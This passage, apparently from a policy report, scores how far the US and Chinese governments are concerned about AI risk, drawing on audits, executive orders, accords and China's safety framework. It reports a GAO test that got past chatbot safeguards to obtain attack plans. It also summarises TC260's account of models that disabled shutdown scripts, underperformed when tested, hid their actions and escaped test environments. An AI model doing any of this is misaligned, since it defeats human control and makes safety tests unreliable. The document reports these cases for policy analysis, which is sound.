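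The American grades are even harder to explain by national policy. Anthropic and xAI are under the same federal government, yet their grades are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. Grades also change faster than governments' views usually do. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave an F to both DeepSeek and Zhipu, the company now known as Z.ai. Both had a D that winter. By summer 2026, DeepSeek had an F again and Z.ai had a D-. Beijing's concern about AI is unlikely to have risen and fallen on that schedule, and the institute had changed some of its indicators and reviewers in the meantime.

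Defenders of company audits can reasonably reply that if nine large developers publish almost no test results for hundreds of models, their government evidently doesn't make them publish, or doesn't enforce the rule. SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion from the regulations themselves, finding that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require frontier developers to assess risks based on what a model can do. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* asked why a country so fixated on AI regulation trails the lightly regulated United States at stopping jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Part of the answer may be that few of China's many AI rules address jailbreaks.

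But the reply holds only for very weak disclosure, which is good evidence that a state doesn't require publication. A state whose companies disclose a lot may still not require them to. American companies told the public about several security incidents involving their agents in 2026, even though Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* points out that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees such disclosure.

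A state that doesn't require companies to publish information may still demand a lot of it in private. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville also describes how Z.ai removed its public list of software vulnerabilities found by one of its models and said future findings would appear in state databases. A frightened government might prefer secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's biological abilities could help someone who wants to do harm.

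Company audits are useful for checking the score for duties on developers (B1). If a law requires a company to publish something and an audit finds that it hasn't, scorers have reason to doubt that anyone enforces the law. Where no such law exists, scorers should read the regulations and leave out the company's grade. Audit results should not affect the score for stated concern.

### Tests by public bodies

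Official testers examine the models themselves, and we can learn something about a government from how its testers get access to a model. The simplest way is to download it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to its parent agency, NIST. CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 had impressed Silicon Valley by matching the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was weaker than Opus 4.8 at cyber tasks and roughly level with Opus 4.6, released that February. Z.ai had published no cyber results of its own, so the test filled a gap. But CAISI didn't need anyone's permission to run it, so it is better evidence of American interest in Chinese capabilities than of American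 power over developers.

Outsiders can audit a closed model only if its developer agrees. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) names Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners in testing and research tied to national security. Such agreements let the government examine closed models, but they don't ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

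*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the apparent counterpart to Western institutes, mainly represented China abroad and did not appear set up to test frontier models independently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research body, does test models. It published evaluations of 15 models from three companies in July 2025, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It works with an industry alliance to get companies to take part. Some tests found high risks, but CAICT anonymised most of the results it reported.

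Anonymity isn't unique to China, and companies may ask for it in return for access. Lingua Sinica mentions that the British institute also withheld the models' names in a set of jailbreak tests. Readers of such results learn that a government looked for and found a danger in some model, but not whether the company responsible fixed it or whether the government made it do so.

A tester can also pose as an ordinary customer. GAO did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, without telling the developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* describes this as a departure from GAO's usual reviews of government. GAO assigned two models to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the power grid. All four at first refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. Investigators got past the safeguards and obtained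 usable information from each in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO accepted Anthropic's point that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. The investigators had also added outside sources and their own experience. Still, the test shows that a public body can examine commercial models for mass-casualty misuse without the developers' permission. The test doesn't raise America's B2 score to 3, because a 3 requires tests before release.

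Joint exercises, in which institutes from several countries test the same model or use the same methods, can show whether a result depends on who ran the test. They also reveal more about access than solo tests do. For an open-weight model, each institute can download a copy. For an unreleased closed model, a company that has given one government access must agree to give it to another, and the first government must be willing to share what it knows. Zeng and colleagues put coordinated safety evaluations first among their proposals, to produce evidence that countries can compare and review. Scorers should give credit for a joint exercise under B2 only if the government's own body took part in the testing, since sending an observer requires no capacity.

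### A checklist for judging the auditor

Before using any of these audits, a scorer should ask five questions about whoever made it.

- Who pays, and who else do the auditors work for? GAO's money comes from Congress, which gives it some distance from the president but less from the legislators who request its reports. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. Yi Zeng also sits on the Future of Life Institute's panel, so any agreement between its grades and his own two assessments is weaker evidence than it looks.
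- What could they see? GAO's reviewers read internal documents and interviewed officials, while SemiAnalysis had only what companies had published. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.
- Could someone else repeat the work? The institute publishes its indicators and evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. Readers who think that call mistaken can discount the indicator only because the institute lists it. GAO withheld its prompts for good reason, since publishing them could help an attacker.
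- Did the audited party get to answer? GAO printed the companies' objections and conceded some of them. The institute's survey let companies fill gaps before grading, and its website gives an address for corrections. The Reuters story on SemiAnalysis quotes no reply from any of the nine developers.
- What happens when evidence is missing? SemiAnalysis recorded that it had found no result and said that this didn't prove there had been no test. In the institute's grading, missing evidence can lower a grade. Scorers who borrow such a grade should find out how much of it rests on silence, and leave a line blank when the auditor had no way to look.

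## Assessing the United States

An assessment of the United States has to start with the orders, plans and agreements that two very different administrations have published since 2023, because outside audits reveal little about how worried the government is about AI risk.

### From Biden's order to the Action Plan

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The first of its eight principles was that "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure", which it said would require standardised evaluations. The order also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the Commerce Department. This binding federal duty lasted less than fifteen months and covered dangers as serious as help with biological weapons and models that evade human control.

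Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed an order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 also emphasizes American leadership. In its introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security, wrote that "The AI race is America's to win". The first of the plan's three pillars is faster innovation.

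The plan does warn that the most powerful models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it recommends that the government test models for those abilities. It has much less on loss of control, although it supports research on controlling AI systems.

The job of testing went to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had just been renamed from the US AI Safety Institute. When the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made the change in June 2025, he criticised the use of regulation in the name of national security. But he kept cyber, biological and chemical risks in CAISI's remit, so a ranking that coded only the name change would overstate the US retreat from concern about AI risk.

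### Thirty days' access for willing developers

The administration's most detailed measure on frontier AI is the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

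Press and legal summaries often simplify the timing. For example, the law firm King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security* places the 30-day period before public release. Under the order's wording, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, so officials might see the model well before the public does.

The order rules out any compulsory version. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to King & Spalding, the White House also said on social media that it was not overseeing models at all, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

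The order also addresses only one kind of danger, attacks on computer systems, including those of rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, so on its own it is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, even though a large enough attack on hospitals or utilities could kill many people.

### The White House Accord

By September, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, and several researchers were warning publicly that AI could kill huge numbers of people. Trump at first rejected restrictions. Axios reported in mid-September that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) quotes him as saying on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

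Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page agreement that no court can enforce. Trump called it "morally binding". Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the meeting but did not sign.

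Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer is the most useful for scoring. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it covers biosecurity and chemical threats and includes controls to stop models from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended. The accord also states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump signed it in the same week that he ruled out brakes on AI, and it addresses more serious subjects than anything in his June order.

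On 3 December 2026, US officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord and agreed dates with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same January date. The White House announced no penalty for missing any of these dates. In early December it was too soon to know whether the companies would meet them.

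On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, the kind many researchers fear most, but in American official documents since September 2026 it can mean any AI, including a customer-service chatbot. A keyword search for "superintelligence" would therefore show a sudden rise in apparent American concern that reflects only the change in vocabulary.

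### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Its first stated purpose, in Trump's words, is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). The force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

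The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. Its charter also requires it to review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing powers. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around the start of February 2027. Until then, the force is weak evidence of US concern about AI risk, because it has no power over developers and its report could conclude that the risk is small.

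The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes an effort to coordinate prosecutions of foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. The department will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Both bodies concentrate on adversaries and criminals, and neither has a mandate to decide whether a company may release a model.

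### The dialogue with China

The White House announced a dialogue with China on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' accounts together, and they are almost identical apart from the name of the dialogue.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
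| Purpose | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

According to CBS News, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Neither text names a specific harm. The reference to a "next" exchange makes sense because China's commerce ministry had already said the first one took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the ministry's statement.

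Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described Washington's aims more fully in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Each government would also be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements didn't explain who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

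On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the exchange as due. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* had reported that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue there. It remains unclear whether their officials held the promised exchange separately, compared testing methods or got the incident channel working, so scorers should treat the exchange as unconfirmed.

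The best-known result of the Shenzhen talks was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November. It is wider than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. In September, the US administration had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Such a command can keep people involved, but so far there is no evidence that the United States has given up a weapon or a plan because of the talks.

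Trump's own remarks after the summit were milder than his remarks in September. On 29 September, according to Cybernews, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. At the summit, VOA reported, he called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and added, "We have to be careful." Afterwards he spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. He did not say in any of these remarks what he thinks could go wrong.

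### Congress, the agencies and the states

The president speaks for the country abroad, but Congress writes federal law, and it had passed no comprehensive AI law by early December 2026. Its members disagree with the president and with one another. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reports, though she speaks only for herself. More than two dozen members from both parties have joined a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

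The most advanced House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would apply only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Trahan has been rewriting it to add more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their own successors. Democrats won both chambers in November, so a version of it might pass the House in 2027, though Trump could veto it. It does not count in this ranking, which is dated December 2026, because it is still a bill.

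Federal agencies also differ. Bessent expressed different views from Lutnick on restricting chip exports, then played this down by saying all officials were following the president's instructions (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). When cabinet members disagree, scorers should record both positions and look for a statement from the president.

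The states have gone further than the federal government. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including models that help with weapons of mass destruction or evade their developers' control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

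New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, when large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Many other state AI laws have little to do with catastrophic risk. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and forbids them to use AI that discriminates against workers.

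Federal officials have tried several times to override or discourage state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and two companion articles describe most of these attempts.

| Date | Federal attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
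| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365: a task force to sue states, and loss of some broadband money for "onerous" laws | In force |
| February 2026 | A White House letter against a Utah bill on frontier AI | The bill died in the state senate |
| March 2026 | A White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill with a three-year freeze on state laws | 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it |
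| July 2026 | An FTC proposal that some state laws conflict with federal rules | The FTC asked for comments |
| July 2026 | A clause in the FRONTIER Act barring new state duties on developers | Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

The Utah bill, which resembles California's law, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. The White House said in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Republican who wrote the bill plans to reintroduce it.

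In May, Colorado's governor signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, believes the replacement removes important testing requirements. So the federal government may have weakened state law without winning a case, although how much the lawsuits influenced Colorado's legislators is unclear.

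### Cautious or unconcerned

This record may mean that the administration takes dangerous AI seriously but treats it as a matter of national security and competition. It may avoid raising alarm because frightened voters or investors might demand limits that would let China catch up. Clayton made the argument most directly when he took charge of the Super Intelligence Force, saying that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries" (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). Bessent likewise argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier.

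The choice of institutions supports this reading. The June order gave the NSA the job of identifying the most dangerous models and made its tests classified. A government that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to keep its testing secret.

Some of the administration's chip decisions fit the security reading poorly, however. If Washington is trying to protect people from AI by winning the race against China, it should be reluctant to help China compete. Yet in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas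 data centres. The later restrictions fit the security reading much better than the earlier approvals.

Federal concern can also be read as low and mostly a reaction to events. Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) calls the June order a "notable departure" for this administration, prompted by the arrival of new frontier models. The accord and the Super Intelligence Force followed a summer of incidents with AI agents. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

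Timing alone doesn't prove that concern is low, because a government that had honestly doubted the danger should also change its policies when AI agents start hacking companies. The opposition to Utah's bill is better evidence of low concern. The bill's requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents would have placed little burden on the largest developers and would not have delayed any model. A White House that feared catastrophe but disliked having fifty different rules could have proposed the same requirements nationally. Instead, in March it asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

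The second reading therefore fits the period up to the summer of 2026 better. The evidence since September is more mixed, because the president has signed a text on biological and chemical threats, his officials have set dates for it, and he has begun to speak of moderate regulation. If a company misses the 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor and the administration does nothing, that would suggest the accord was mainly for show. If the administration instead responds by asking Congress to make the audits compulsory, that would be strong evidence of real concern.

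### The federal scores

The scores below cover only the federal government, as of early December 2026. The count of repeated warnings begins in January 2025 because Trump revoked the order that contained many of Biden's warnings.

| Line | Low | High | Reason for the low value | Reason for the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: gravest harm named | 2 | 3 | The Action Plan warns of AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction | The accord covers models that hack systems without anyone intending it, which is close to loss of control |
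| S2: authority | 2 | 3 | The Action Plan is a national strategy | The president signed the accord |
| S3: persistence | 1 | 2 | The plan's warning dates from 2025, and the statements on control are all from 2026 | The plan (2025) and the accord (2026) both cover biological and chemical threats |
| B1: duties on developers | 1 | 1 | The accord and the June order set out voluntary steps | No federal law requires more |
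| B2: public capacity | 1 | 2 | CAISI tests models, but a scorer may not find a budget of its own within its parent agency's | A scorer who finds that budget can count it as a funded body |
| B3: cost accepted | 0 | 1 | Competition with China could explain the spending on testing | Testing for biological and chemical risks is money spent on AI risk |

The high S1 value is debatable. A model that breaks into another company's system has acted outside its instructions, but its developer may still be able to shut it down. A strict scorer would also object that the accord only lists subjects for companies to monitor and doesn't claim that AI will cause harm in any of them. That scorer would rely on the Action Plan and give the United States 2, 2 and 1.

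S2 and S3 depend on the statement chosen for S1, so the high values should not simply be added up. If the accord counts as a warning about loss of control, the scores are 3 for gravity, 3 for authority and 1 for persistence. If it counts as a repeated warning about misuse, they are 2, 3 and 2. Both sets add up to 7, so that is the upper limit for stated concern, which ranges from 5 to 7 out of 9. Backing ranges from 2 to 4 out of 9.

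The United States doesn't get a 3 on B2 for CAISI's reports on DeepSeek and Z.ai, because those models were already public. It gets no points on B3 for its controls on chips or its now-lifted controls on Anthropic's models, because motives other than AI risk could explain them.

If state law counted, B1 would change most. California's law would raise it from 1 to 2, and to 3 once the state applied the law to a named developer. B3 could also rise to 2 if public evidence showed that American companies opposed a duty concerned with catastrophic risk. In May, for example, the tech trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but a scorer would have to check that the group objected to duties of that kind. B2 would stay the same, because neither California's law nor New York's creates a body that tests models before release.

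State law should have a separate column beside the federal scores, to show that American developers face more duties than the federal government has imposed. Counting it in the federal scores would also settle the uncertain S1 score at 3, because California's legislature has explicitly named models that evade control. But the federal government would then get credit for a warning from a state whose power to make such laws it has spent a year trying to limit.

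## Assessing China

China kept the same leadership from the Bletchley summit to the end of 2026, so scorers can count its warnings over the whole period without a break like the one Trump's return made in the American record. However, the most specific Chinese warnings come from a standards committee and scientists, who have much less authority than the Communist Party's leaders.

### Party and State Council texts

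In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee, which outranks every ministry, decided to set up oversight of AI safety. The decision lists no specific harms, so scorers have to infer them from related texts. Singer and colleagues note that the decision placed this goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics, and that the official explainer mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An official from Jiangsu province went further in People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, and called for research on "frontier safety technology".

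The Economist read the same decision as Xi Jinping's "clearest signal yet" that he takes seriously the concerns of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes that judgment with approval. But the explainer is better evidence of what the committee meant, and the harms it mentions are social and diplomatic.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. According to Singer and colleagues, the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The tone was more serious than in 2024, but the passages they quote still don't name a specific danger.

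Leaders of the State Council, China's cabinet, have been similarly vague. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious threat that people ignore. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang called for a global framework for governing AI "as soon as possible". In these remarks, which MIRI collected, neither leader explained what might go wrong.

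The Party's recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), published in October 2025, call for AI to spread through the economy and for better laws, policies and ethical rules to govern it. Listing such tools scores no points for gravity on the scoring sheet.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi went further when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he also said AI must always remain under human control.

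Under the code book, a goal such as "under human control" doesn't count as naming a harm unless the speaker says what it should prevent. According to Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), Xi wanted laws, risk assessments, early warnings and emergency response in order to stop autonomous systems from operating beyond meaningful human control, and he compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider. That stated purpose is enough to count as a warning about loss of control from the head of the ruling party, though a scorer should check the paraphrase against the Chinese text of the speech.

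In the same part of the speech, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but the complaint fits American chip controls. He also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Much of the speech was about who benefits from AI, and control was one of its four themes.

### Ministries and the new organisation in Shanghai

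The Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The plan includes a call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework" (quoted by MIRI), and much of it covers infrastructure, data, standards and help for poorer countries. The ministry was blunter on 15 September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

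Other ministries worry more about attackers. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for stronger AI security and that officials are wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. That wariness does not necessarily mean they are also concerned about Chinese models.

China's largest diplomatic project on AI is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the 29 founders and reports that the UN secretary-general attended. Arab 48 counts ten African and twelve Asian members, and also names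 Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Serbia and Belarus.

The organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". That phrase is too general to score for gravity. The organisation's membership is better evidence of China's diplomatic reach than of its concern about AI risk, at least until the organisation sets a standard or runs a test.

### Three versions of the safety framework

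The most detailed official warnings are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has issued each September since 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, guided the latest version. The framework is guidance, and developers face no penalty for ignoring it.

| Version | Main subject | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
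| 1.0, September 2024 | Flaws in AI systems and risks in their use | Easier access to biological and chemical weapons; loss of human control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Adds wider effects on jobs and ethics | Adds a principle on preventing loss of control |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Adds agents and robots | Models that deceive evaluators, take resources or refuse instructions |

The entry for version 1.0 is based on Elmgren and Guest's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* (2024). Version 2.0 paired specific risks with technical countermeasures and called for "an AI safety assessment system", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. The description of the changes in subject is based on a Chinese law professor's account in OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026).

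TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model pursuing a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass security measures. It also warns that some models may deceive their evaluators, hide their capabilities, or refuse users' instructions.

A separate box in the document describes cases from industry reports. After a user ordered them to shut down, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better assessment. Still others broke out of isolated test environments and entered real systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could defeat human intervention and make safety tests unreliable.

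The preface also raises recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better versions of themselves. TC260 says AI already shows signs of this and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their ability to predict and control it. Elsewhere the framework calls for shared international norms on catastrophic risks and timely action against dangers to human survival. Few official texts from any major power are as specific about these risks.

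The same document calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority. It also uses *anquan*, the word for both safety and security, much more broadly than a document on catastrophe would need to. Its list of risks inherent to AI includes foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews points out that it also covers threats to the state's ideological security, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes a right not to be forced to take sides.

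### Scientists and the China AI Safety and Development Association

China's starkest warnings come from scientists who advise the state. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that people had found a way to create a new and far more powerful species. Singer and colleagues quote him as saying, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Yi Zeng, whose indices feature in earlier sections, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

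Yao and Zeng helped to build the China AI Safety and Development Association, together with Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the British and American institutes announced at Bletchley, which made Chinese experts want a counterpart. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role during 2024. The association was eventually set up as a network of existing bodies, so the government didn't have to choose between the rival groups. It launched at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025.

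The association's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies linked to the industry ministry. It represents them abroad and advises the government. A document it presented in Paris proposed early warning thresholds for "AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

Singer and colleagues, writing for Carnegie in June 2025, doubted the association's influence. It appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and about £50 million a year. Fu said that it had government support, but nobody had explained which ministry supported it. Its website was only in English, and its Chinese name puts development before safety, reversing the order in its English name. Singer and colleagues suspected that the Party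 backed it mainly to have a seat in international discussions, while domestic policy concentrated on growth.

They also saw promise in the association, which gave a platform to people who seemed sincerely worried. The Politburo's language that April suggested that some of these people's ideas had reached the leadership. Domestic companies had made a little progress as well. Seventeen, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides.

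Carnegie's team proposed the next Shanghai conference, in July 2025, as an early test of how seriously top leaders would take frontier safety. Li Qiang's call for a global framework was at best weak evidence that they took it seriously. Xi's speech a year later was stronger evidence, though it doesn't prove that the association persuaded him. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after version 2.0 came out, judged that academic debates on governing AI had limited influence on policy.

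### Content rules and capability rules

China has more binding rules on AI than the American federal government does. Most of them concern what AI produces and how it affects users, so the number of rules can make China look more worried about catastrophe than their content shows.

| Rule | Year | Main concern | Tied to dangerous capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2021 | What platforms show people | No |
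| Deepfakes | 2022 | Visible labels on synthetic media | No |
| Generative AI services | 2023 | Assessment and registration of public services, mainly to control content | No |
| Labelling | 2025 | Marking AI-generated content | No |
| Human-like services | 2026 | Users' emotional dependence and welfare | No |
| Registration of technology exports | 2026 | Transfers of 40 technologies abroad | In part |

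Singer and colleagues found that the assessments required under the 2023 rules focused mainly on keeping politically sensitive content out of a model's answers. A provider could pass them with a model that is good at hacking or evading control.

The last rule in the table is the only real exception. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* counts 23 related to AI. The draft would ban the export of AI with high success rates at running malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping test environments or copying itself. Exporters would need a licence for other frontier models, which the draft identifies by size, training compute or leaderboard rank.

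The ban was still a proposal in November, but one part took effect at once. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register any export of the 40 technologies beforehand, including transfers already under way, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). So China does impose a binding duty on companies that depends partly on a model's dangerous abilities, but the duty is only to register exports. The rule does not require companies to test the model, limit its abilities or delay its release in China.

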